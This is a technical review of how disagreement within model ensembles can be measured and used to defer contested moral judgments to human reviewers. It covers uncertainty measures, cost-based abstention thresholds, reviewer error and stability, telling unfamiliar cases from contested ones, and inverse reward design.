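Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information lacks several properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. For instance, such a measure should be highest when a model knows nothing. A common way to represent knowing nothing is to spread the probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, but mutual information is then only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1, although those members at least agree that the case has a clear answer. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance". That is a serious problem for measuring ignorance, but less so for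 flagging conflict.

They also object that mutual information changes when all the answers shift by the same amount. For example, it is 0.04 bits for answers spread evenly between 30% and 70%, and 0.08 bits for answers spread evenly between 45% and 85%.

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information can fail to rise when answers spread further apart around the same average. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim, but it appears to be mistaken. The entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so spreading answers around a fixed average always lowers their average entropy. The total entropy stays the same, so mutual information has to rise. Wimmer and colleagues' example compares two sets of answers with different averages.

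In three of their four experiments, average entropy started high and fell as the training set grew. If it measured only the ambiguity in the data, it shouldn't depend on how many examples the models were trained on. A small set of moral labels could therefore make cases look more contested than they are.

The two terms also tend to rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) computed both for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

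Some of the rest probably comes from easy cases, where both terms are close to zero. Among cases with the same total entropy, one term can rise only if the other falls by the same amount. A developer should therefore check whether the terms still distinguish between cases once the easy ones are removed. They may not. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the data are substantially ambiguous, as moral judgments often are.

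Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's main example, every training case is of one kind, and a hidden rule determines the labels of another kind that never appears in training. Adding more cases of the first kind never reveals the rule, but a single label of the missing kind does. The diary case has the same structure. "More data" therefore has to mean data of the right kind, and a developer who responds to disagreement by collecting more of the same cases may be wasting money.

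Young also shows that an ensemble can miss this uncertainty. In one experiment, groups of eight small networks learned from many versions of such a problem, with different hidden rules. The true mutual information was 0.53 bits throughout, but the networks' estimate fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005 because all eight learned that the safest answer was close to 50%. They had stopped disagreeing and now shared the same doubt, even though a few labels would have nearly settled the question. Language models trained on arguments for both sides of a moral question might learn to hedge in the same way.

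When training doesn't force the networks towards one answer, their disagreement can depend on arbitrary settings. Young proves that for simple linear models that fit their training data exactly, doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the variance of the answers. A mutual information of 0.2 bits may therefore mean different things in ensembles trained with different settings.

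### Replies and alternatives

Jain and Bates accept that mutual information has drawbacks, but use it because it has a clear conceptual basis and has worked well in practice. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, cite a proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must be correlated. If so, a correlation between the two estimates doesn't by itself show that the split has failed.

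In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They treat mutual information as a rough estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and show that the estimate can be far off even in very simple problems. In their experiments, mutual information still worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next. They suggest this is because it estimates what a model would learn from the next label more accurately than what the model would learn in the long run.

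They propose deriving the measure from the decision to be made and how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose two models estimate the probability that an act is wrong at 1% and 9%. If wrongly approving the act is as bad as wrongly blocking it, both estimates lead to approval, and finding out which is right would not change the decision. If wrongly approving it is 20 times as bad, the system should block any act with more than about a 4.8% chance of being wrong. The two estimates then lead to different decisions, so the disagreement matters.

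Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, extend this approach and give the two terms more modest names, "average entropy" and "predictive disagreement". They show that the entropy and variance measures come from the same formula with different ways of scoring errors, so a developer who chooses a scoring rule also chooses a measure. The formula has a third term for the gap between the models and reality, and nobody can calculate that gap from the models' answers alone. It would be large if every member had confidently learned the "harm" rule and most people judged the diary by consent.

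Some researchers don't think the old distinction needs replacing. Alamri and colleagues quote a 2026 paper in which Sale and colleagues attribute the distinction's alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes variance, calculated separately for each label, as an alternative to the entropy split. Like entropy, variance divides exactly into two parts. For the models at 0.95 and 0.05, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.0475 is the models' own uncertainty and 0.2025 is disagreement. The disagreement part doesn't change when every model's answer shifts by the same amount, which removes one of Wimmer and colleagues' objections.

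Toure and Stephens think variance is a weak measure of disagreement about rare but serious outcomes. When the average probability is 1%, the variance can't exceed about 0.01, however much the models disagree. They divide the variance for each label by twice its average probability, and the results add up to roughly the mutual information. A disagreement between 1% and 9% then counts for much more than one between 46% and 54%, although the variance is the same. They tested the idea on photographs of diabetic eye disease, deferring cases where the models disagreed about the severe grades. Their measure of severe cases wrongly passed as safe was 34.7% lower than when they deferred by mutual information. A moral classifier could similarly prioritize disagreement about whether an act is gravely wrong.

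A more radical alternative replaces the single average with a set of probabilities. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that one probability distribution can't express ignorance, because it must assign definite probabilities even when nothing is known. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, represent an ensemble's answers as a set of probabilities and measure its size. With two verdicts, the size is the range between the lowest and highest answers, which is 0.9 for models at 0.05 and 0.95, and 0 for models that all give 0.5. But one badly trained model can determine the result. Nine models at 0.95 and one at 0.05 also have a range of 0.9, although their mutual information is only 0.30 bits. The range is reasonable to use if any credible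 objection should trigger a review and the developer has already removed models that fit the labels poorly.

### How many members, and which measure

Wimmer and colleagues note that most deep ensembles have only five to ten members, because training more takes too much computation. They used ten and found that the overall pattern did not depend much on the number of members. The mutual information for a single case can still vary a lot from one ensemble to another. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that gives an act a 95% chance of being wrong, and half produce one that gives it 5%. With unlimited members, the mutual information would be 0.71 bits. Among ensembles of five, about 6% would by chance contain only one kind of model and show no disagreement, and another 31% would give 0.49 bits. With ten members, 89% of ensembles would give at least 0.62 bits.

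Ten members are therefore a sensible minimum for comparing cases when the models divide fairly evenly, but including rare rules requires more. The developer needs 14 members for a 95% chance of including a rule at least once if 20% of runs reach it, and 59 members if 5% of runs do.

When models give only hard verdicts, vote entropy is the natural measure. It equals the mutual information calculated as if each model were completely certain, so it can't detect shared doubt. To detect that, the developer has to ask each model for a probability or sample its verdict many times. When probabilities are available, it is best to keep average entropy and mutual information separate, so that a reviewer can see which one made the case stand out.

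When models predict ratings on a scale, the variance between their average predictions can miss disagreement. Suppose one model predicts that every rater will give an act 3 out of 5 for wrongness, and another predicts that half will give it 1 and half 5. Both predict an average of 3, so the variance between their averages is zero, but their mutual information is 1 bit because they expect completely different ratings. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information for this reason when models predict numbers.

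Two free-text replies can express the same verdict in different words, so they have to be sorted first. The developer can group replies by verdict, with "it depends" as its own group, and use the share of each model's replies in each group as that model's probabilities. Small samples produce some disagreement by chance. If four models are each evenly divided between two verdicts and each is sampled ten times, they will show about 0.06 bits of mutual information on average. Grouping by verdict also hides cases in which models reach the same verdict for different reasons.

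## Setting the threshold and handing the case to a person

A measure of disagreement ranks cases from the most settled to the most doubtful. The developer must then choose the point at which the system stops deciding and hands the case to a person. That choice depends on how much harm mistakes cause and how well people decide the cases they receive.

### Ranking cases and drawing a line

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough. Researchers were studying the idea by 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). The developer gives each case a score, such as the mutual information between the ensemble's members, and picks a threshold. The system decides the cases on the confident side of the threshold and defers the rest.

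Suppose an ensemble gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right. A perfect disagreement score would rank all 100 mistakes as the most doubtful cases. Deferring the 50 most doubtful would then leave 50 mistakes among 950 answers, an error rate of 5.3%, and deferring 100 would leave none. If the score were unrelated to the mistakes, deferring 100 cases would catch only about ten of them, and the error rate would stay at about 10%. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases the ensemble answers, and the curves of real systems usually lie between these extremes.

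*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. The developer can set a maximum error rate and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest error rate. An organisation whose staff can review 150 of every 1,000 cases would set a minimum coverage of 85%.

Small test sets make either choice risky. If the system makes no mistakes on 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) therefore has the developer state both a target error rate and how sure they want to be of meeting it.

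Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examine why real systems fall short of the perfect ranking. Some cases are so ambiguous that even the best possible model would get many of them wrong. A model can also be too simple for the task, or face new cases that differ from its training data. The score may also rank cases badly. Developers often try to improve a score by recalibrating it, so that the model is right on 80% of the cases scored at 80%. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual recalibration methods barely improve the curve, because they rescale the scores but leave the cases in nearly the same order.

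### What each mistake costs

An error rate treats all mistakes alike. Chow's rule, named after one of the researchers who studied abstention in 1970, takes their costs into account. Suppose that wrongly permitting an act costs 10, wrongly forbidding one costs 2, and asking a person costs 1. If p is the probability that the act is wrong, the expected costs are:

- 10p for permitting it
- 2(1 − p) for forbidding it
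- 1 for asking a person

Permitting has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 0.1, and forbidding does when p is above 0.5. The system should therefore ask only when p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Probability that the act is wrong | Cost of permitting | Cost of forbidding | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | permit |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | ask |
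| 0.6 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | forbid |

If wrongly permitting costs a, wrongly forbidding costs b and asking costs c, the system asks when

c/a < p < 1 − c/b

When a and b are both 1, this becomes the symmetrical version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which defers when p is between c and 1 − c. If the penalty for asking a person is too high, no value of p satisfies the condition. In the example, the system would never ask if that penalty were more than about 1.67.

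The rule needs accurate probabilities, so recalibration matters even though it hardly changes the ranking. If only 45% of the acts that the models score at 0.6 are wrong, forbidding one has an expected loss of 1.1, and the system should have asked a person. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. It proposes instead to limit how often the system may abstain, which also avoids having to quantify how bad each kind of error is.

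Telling a language model the penalty for a wrong answer and letting it decide when to abstain seems to work badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. But the 2025 models they tested answered almost every question, however large the penalty.

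Scores improved when the researchers applied the cost rule outside the models, using the confidence each model had reported. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models still averaged below the zero they would have scored by never answering, because their reported confidence was too high for the rule to work well. A developer should therefore keep the threshold in a separate program and check the reported probabilities before relying on them.

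### Costly mistakes and contested cases

Suppose the developer trained the models on the full split of raters' answers, so that p is their estimate of the share of people who would call the act wrong. At p = 0.6, the system in the example forbids the act without asking a reviewer, even though an estimated 40% of people would permit it. At p = 0.15, the system does ask a reviewer, even though an estimated 85% would permit the act.

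The rule limits the harm from mistakes, as it was designed to, but finding contested cases requires a different threshold. A developer might decide that a person should see any case on which at least 30% of people would reject the system's verdict, which means deferring between 0.3 and 0.7. To cover both concerns, the system would defer between 0.1 and 0.7. Research on content moderation has also found that how contested a case is can differ from how risky it is to decide.

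Both thresholds use the average probability, so a developer who also wants to catch disagreement between models needs a third threshold, based on mutual information or a similar measure. The system should then show the reviewer which threshold the case crossed, because each requires a different response.

### Votes that pass a statistical test

When models give hard verdicts, the developer has to decide how large a majority is large enough. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test. The test estimates which verdict most models would give if the training run were repeated endlessly with new random choices. The ensemble is a small sample of those models. It answers only if a lead as large as the one in its vote would be unlikely if the two leading verdicts were equally common among all those models. Otherwise it abstains.

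With ten models and the usual 5% significance level, a 9 to 1 vote passes because a fair coin would give a result at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. An 8 to 2 vote fails because the corresponding figure is about 11%. With five models, even a unanimous vote fails, since a fair coin would produce one about 6% of the time. Accordingly, Black and colleagues found that their five-model ensembles abstained on every case.

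They tested the method on seven datasets, mostly from medicine and finance. Among 24 single models that differed only in their seeds, at least two disagreed on between 4% and 57% of test cases, depending on the dataset. No two selective ensembles of ten models gave conflicting verdicts, but the ensembles abstained on 29% of cases in a small set of German credit records and on 3% to 6% in the other sets.

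The guarantee is that, for any case, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving a verdict other than the one most training runs would give. That verdict may still be wrong. If 19 out of 20 training runs on the privacy cases produce the "harm" rule, as in the earlier example, about 91% of ten-model ensembles would pass the test and call publishing the diary permissible, and nearly all the rest would abstain. Retraining would hardly ever reverse that verdict, even if most people would reject it.

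The test also gets worse at finding disagreement as the ensemble grows. With 20 models, a vote of 15 to 5 passes, although the majority's share is smaller than in the 8 to 2 vote that failed. With 1,000 models, 532 to 468 passes. A large ensemble can identify the more common verdict even when the models are almost evenly divided. That helps someone who wants consistent answers, but a developer who treats a 60–40 split as a warning should instead set the threshold as a fixed share of dissenting votes.

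### Abstaining from arbitrary verdicts

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a fixed threshold of this kind. They train 101 models on random resamples of the data and calculate self-consistency, the chance that two models picked at random agree about a case. It is 1 when the vote is unanimous and about 0.5 when the models are evenly split. In most of their examples, the system abstains when self-consistency is below 0.75, which happens when 15 or more of the 101 models disagree with the majority.

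One of their datasets, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants and is widely used to study predictions of reoffending. Average error rates did not show how much predictions varied between models. For almost half of the people in the test set, self-consistency was too low for the system to answer. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction about each person depended almost entirely on which resample a model learned from.

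Abstaining also removed many mistakes. On census data about income, single models were wrong on 17% of cases on average. The ensemble was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered, while predictions for the cases it declined would have been wrong nearly 40% of the time. But it abstained more often for men than for women, so a developer should check whether one group has to wait for human decisions more often than another.

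To reduce abstentions, Cooper and colleagues also tried replacing each model with the majority vote of a group of models. The system then answered more cases, but 14% of its answers on the income data were wrong. Combining models before the final vote made the votes more alike, as in Kirsch's experiments with grouped networks. A moral case that split the original models could therefore pass the threshold just because the models had been grouped.

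### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

The cost example assumed that the reviewer was always right, so asking cost only 1. Suppose instead that the reviewer misjudges 10% of wrong acts and 10% of permissible ones. Asking then costs 1 + 0.1 × 10p + 0.1 × 2(1 − p), or 1.2 + 0.8p. The system should now ask only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.29, a much narrower range than the earlier 0.1 to 0.5.

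Learning to defer means modelling the person's likely errors as well as the machine's. If the models get about 70% of a certain kind of case right and the reviewer gets about 60%, the system should decide those cases itself, even though its confidence is low. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, describe two earlier versions. In 2017 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel used selective deferral to make decisions more accurate and fairer, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train one model to both predict and defer.

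Bondi and colleagues built a simple system of this type for photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. They searched for the range of scores in which handing pictures to people would most improve accuracy, while limiting how many pictures people had to check. In past data, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the ensemble 97.2%. Picking the correct answer whenever either one had it would have given 99.4%. They estimated that deferring 1% of the pictures to people could cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to three.

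This method needs records of when the reviewer was wrong. For the photographs, Bondi and colleagues used the consensus of several volunteers as the correct answer, but most contested moral cases have no comparable consensus.

### Errors without an answer key

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, study systems that send doubtful predictions to an expert. They distinguish two kinds of failure, mistakes that escape review and correct predictions that the expert reviews unnecessarily. In their experiments with language models, auditing an ensemble instead of a single model let far fewer mistakes through and required only moderately more reviews. But they assume that the expert can correctly label every case sent for review, and they use that label to define both kinds of failure.

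Without correct labels, the developer needs a substitute to measure errors against, and the choice of substitute affects the threshold. Suppose raters are unanimous about 800 of 1,000 cases and divide 60 to 40 over the other 200, and the system always gives the majority verdict. If the majority is right by definition, the system makes no errors and there is no reason to defer any case. If a verdict counts as an error whenever a randomly chosen rater would reject it, the error rate is 8%, and deferring the 200 contested cases brings it to zero. The second measure therefore suits a flag for contested cases, though it measures dissent among raters rather than error.

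Verdicts reached after long discussion are one possible stand-in. An easier option is to have a second panel decide a sample of the cases again, without seeing the original verdicts, and count how often the two panels disagree. Frequent disagreement would show that the first decisions were unreliable, but agreement would not prove them right, because two panels drawn from the same group could share a prejudice.

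Choosing the stand-in is partly a moral decision. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that developers can't avoid moral commitments by collecting people's opinions, since they must still decide whose opinions count and how to combine them. In their example, a moderation system has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. A panel of child-protection workers and a panel of historians might judge it differently, so the system's measured error rate would depend on which panel the developer chose. Baum and Slavkovik add that deferring is also a morally significant choice. The system must still either show or hide the photograph while it waits for a reviewer.

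### What the reviewer sees

The right reviewer depends on why a case is unclear, and might be a researcher, a manager with authority over the relevant rule, or the family concerned. Disagreement among models doesn't reveal why the case is unclear, so whoever first receives it needs the power to pass it on.

Developers often estimate how well a system and its reviewers will do together by combining the system's answers with decisions people made on their own. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know a machine has passed them the case. Bondi and colleagues tested this by showing 198 people 80 camera pictures that a system had deferred. Each picture came with a notice of the deferral, the system's prediction, both, or neither.

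People were right about 58.4% of the pictures with no message and 61.9% of those with only the notice. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%. When a wrong prediction appeared without the notice, people were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% for the same pictures under the other conditions. They followed the prediction most when they were least sure of their own answer.

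The researchers chose the pictures so that the system was right about exactly half of them, and they doubt that the results will hold for every task. But in flagged moral cases, too, reviewers may feel unsure and the models' verdicts are unreliable. It seems safer for the reviewer to record a judgment first and see the models' verdicts later, if at all.

A notice that the model is deferring can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, the AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other group, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed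 the message "the model defers to you".

| On conditions where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. Every clinician in that group had confirmed beforehand that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions that still had predictions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though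 this comparison was exploratory.

The notice may have helped in the camera study because each picture raised only one question. A moral reviewer's task could be closer to the clinicians'. If a screen shows "harm: unlikely" and "deception: unlikely" but "consent: deferred to you", the reviewer may give consent too little weight. Requiring a written answer on the deferred point might help, but developers should test this with their own reviewers.

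### Asking the same person twice

Even a careful reviewer may judge the same case differently a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

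In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered enough questions for analysis. They gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time on three easy comparisons, and between 86% and 88% of the time on three contested ones. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves in about 24% of pairs of answers to the same question. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, since people took longer over their unusual answers. They wavered more when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

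One comparison split the group almost evenly, with 53% of answers for one patient and 47% for the other, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people disagreeing with each other rather than changing their own answers, so asking one reviewer repeatedly would not have revealed it.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models trained to predict these choices made more errors for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were unstable.

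Some of these people seemed to simplify their rule over time and consider fewer of the patients' features, while others changed in no clear direction. Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI should follow when a person's answers change. A later answer may reflect better reasoning, or only tiredness. Asking reviewers for their reasons each time would help distinguish these, because the choices alone don't show why someone changed their mind.

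### When reviewers disagree

Adding reviewers makes the verdict more reliable when they make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer. It helps much less when they hold different values. Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers would call an act wrong. A randomly chosen panel of three will have a majority for "permissible" about 35% of the time, and a panel of eleven about 25%. The verdict then depends on who is working that day, just as the single-model system's verdict on the diary depended on the random seed.

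A larger panel would show which view is more common, but it would not answer the minority's objections. The organisation needs to decide in advance how to handle such cases. It might take the more easily reversed option, such as delaying publication of the diary, or let the people most affected decide. It could also revise the written rule instead of deciding the case. Whatever it does, it should record the split, because recording only the verdict "wrong" would make a 6 to 5 decision look unanimous.

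### When a decision becomes a label

Developers want to add reviewers' decisions to the training data so that the system refers fewer cases to people over time. For contested cases, this can make later models agree where people don't. Suppose one reviewer handles 100 cases of harmless disclosure without consent and calls every disclosure wrong, although 40% of people would have permitted them. An ensemble retrained on those decisions will probably learn that such disclosures are wrong. Its members will then be confident and agree with each other, so neither mutual information nor entropy will flag the next such case.

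The effect can also spread to easy cases. In the privacy example, calling the diary wrong leaves only two of the four rules, "no consent" and "either", and both forbid posting a stranger's shopping list. The system would forbid the post without asking a person, although few people would object to it.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) shows that a developer can easily remove disagreement on purpose. One of its methods reverses a training label when the average prediction of many good models strongly contradicts it. Another repeatedly finds the two models that disagree most and corrects the less accurate one. In the paper's experiments, the second method often brought disagreement close to zero without much loss of accuracy.

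Reversing labels that the models strongly contradict is useful when the labels record facts, such as whether someone repaid a loan. In moral data, such a label may be a minority rater's considered view, and reversing it would erase evidence that the case is contested.

To keep the models from agreeing on cases that divide people, the developer can collect several independent judgments on each flagged case and train on the share of people who gave each answer. A case that divides people 60 to 40 should then still fall within the contest threshold of 0.3 to 0.7 and be flagged. If only one person has decided a case, the system can apply the decision to that case without adding it to the training data. Reviewers should also see a random sample of the cases the system decides alone, because otherwise they would not notice if it stopped flagging unclear ones.

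## Telling moral difficulty from unfamiliarity

A reviewer who receives a flagged case will probably assume that it is morally hard. But the models may disagree only because the case is unlike anything in their training data. Whether a case is familiar and whether people agree about it are separate matters, which gives four possibilities:

| | Settled: informed people agree | Contested: informed people disagree |
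|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Reading a flatmate's diary without permission. The models agree confidently. | A kind of lie that 60% of raters call wrong. Models trained on the full split share the doubt; models trained on majority labels agree confidently. |
| **Unfamiliar** | Posting a stranger's shopping list. The models may well disagree. | Publishing a dead person's diary without consent or harm. The models may well disagree. |

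Disagreement among models doesn't distinguish the shopping list from the diary, so using it as a signal wrongly flags the list. It also fails to flag the lie.

Suppose that of 1,000 requests, 700 are familiar and settled, 150 are familiar and contested, 120 are unfamiliar and settled, and 30 are unfamiliar and contested. If the models disagree about every unfamiliar case and no others, the system flags 150 cases, of which only 30 are contested, and misses 150 of the 180 contested cases. A real ensemble's disagreements wouldn't match unfamiliarity so exactly, but the example shows that a flag can detect unfamiliarity perfectly and still be poor at finding morally contested cases.

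### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothes

Image researchers have tried to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset made up half of ordinary handwritten digits and half of ambiguous ones. They made the ambiguous digits by blending the internal codes of two real digits, so that a picture might pass for either a 4 or a 9, for example. They gave each of these pictures several labels in proportion to how plausible each label was. They trained networks on both halves, then tested them on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen.

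The clear digits correspond to moral cases like the flatmate's diary, the ambiguous digits to cases like the lie that divides raters, and the clothes to unfamiliar cases. A single network's entropy was rightly high for ambiguous digits, but for clothes it ranged from low to high. A randomly chosen picture of clothing had higher entropy than a randomly chosen digit only about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

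Mukhoti and colleagues then measured familiarity directly. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and they calculated how densely the training pictures' lists cluster around a new picture's list. With a suitable network, this density separated clothes from digits 99.9% of the time. With two other designs, the rates were only 71% and 89%, because those networks gave some clothes nearly the same numbers as digits.

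Their procedure checks density first. If the density is low, the picture is unfamiliar, and the system ignores the entropy. If the density is high, high entropy means the picture is ambiguous. This order matters for moral cases too, because a model that gives an unfamiliar case a 50% chance of being morally wrong hasn't learned that people are divided over it.

Their method uses one network, but they also tested ensembles. In a simple problem with five networks, mutual information was high only in a gap with no training data, while total entropy was high both there and where the labels were mixed. Disagreement also helped choose which pictures to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by a single network's entropy kept yielding ambiguous digits, and accuracy peaked at about 50%. Selecting by density reached 70% with 240 labels, and selecting by an ensemble's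 mutual information also did far better than entropy.

These results support treating disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity, but the experiment made unfamiliar inputs easier to tell from ambiguous ones than they would be among moral cases. When Mukhoti and colleagues created the ambiguous digits, they filtered out junk images using the mutual information of an earlier ensemble, which removed many of the images most likely to make models disagree. They also supplied 60,000 ambiguous digits for training, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues discarded moral scenarios on which their workers disagreed. Finally, the unfamiliar images, such as shirts, looked nothing like digits, while a description of an unfamiliar moral case may use only familiar words.

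An ensemble can also miss unfamiliar cases. On another simple problem, with two crescent-shaped groups of points, three networks were uncertain only along the boundary between the groups and agreed confidently on points far from all the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simplicity of the problem, which led every network to generalise in the same way.

### Photographs and language models

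The separation was much weaker on realistic photographs. When Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks on a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, density separated them from familiar ones at most 63% of the time. In a later comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, the same method was the worst at recognising corrupted photographs, at 67.5%. The best method measured distance from the training data, but it was the only one trained on the same corruptions, and it lost its lead under more severe corruption. Its scores barely correlated with how much human raters disagreed about a picture. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer could pair the method with a separate measure of ambiguity.

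How developers build the ensemble also matters. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues changed the amount of training data in one experiment and randomized some of the labels in another. Ideally, disagreement should change only with the amount of data, and average entropy only with the random labels. For networks trained from scratch on a large collection of photographs, disagreement came close to this ideal, but average entropy also changed with the amount of data.

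The result was much worse for three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained one. They disagreed very little, and their disagreement had a correlation above 0.9 with the random labels, compared with about 0.3 for networks trained from scratch on the same task. Most moral classifiers start from a pretrained language model, so their disagreement may be a poor guide to unfamiliarity as well as to moral difficulty. Developers would have to check this on text, since de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned only image networks.

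Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Certainty* that language models' uncertainty estimates are close to random when questions are ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes two more errors, in opposite directions. When a question has several valid answers, uncertainty scores rise as if the model lacked knowledge. When a question leaves out something important, the model often picks one interpretation and answers confidently.

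Both errors could affect the diary. A model may look ignorant because it can produce good arguments for each side, or certain because its answer rests on an unstated assumption that the author would have agreed. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggests training a separate classifier to recognise ambiguous questions. The classifier's predictions helped to identify a model's errors even after the researchers had combined all the usual uncertainty scores. The equivalent for moral cases would be a model trained on how much raters disagree, and its training data would need to include contested cases.

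### A robot that avoids lava and gold

Treating unfamiliar cases with caution can be sensible even when we don't know whether they are dangerous. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores what a robot does. The robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests the robot only on maps with dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that it might encounter lava. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive into the lava.

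Inverse reward design treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot considers many possible reward functions, each with its own weight for every kind of terrain, and gives each one a probability:

P(w | formula) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a set of weights, P(w) is its prior probability, and φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the designer's formula on the training maps. So w·φ is the score that those weights give to the intended behaviour. The number β is higher for a more competent designer, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would give every formula a high score. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero. Changing the weight on lava changes neither w·φ nor Z(w), so the robot learns nothing about whether lava is good or bad.

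Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves travel worth five points, and the robot considers three equally likely weights for lava: −20, 0 and +20. They average zero, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst of the rewards it considers, so it counts the lava as −20 and goes around.

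In simulations, this robot crossed lava much less often than one that took the formula literally. It also handled a problem very like the diary. During training, two sensors agreed about every terrain, but in the test, one sensor's reading for lava matched a target and the other's matched grass. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer meant it to follow, so it went to a target on which both agreed. The method worked less well when the designer's formula scored the output of a terrain classifier instead of the raw sensor readings. This made it harder to infer which rewards fitted the intended behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

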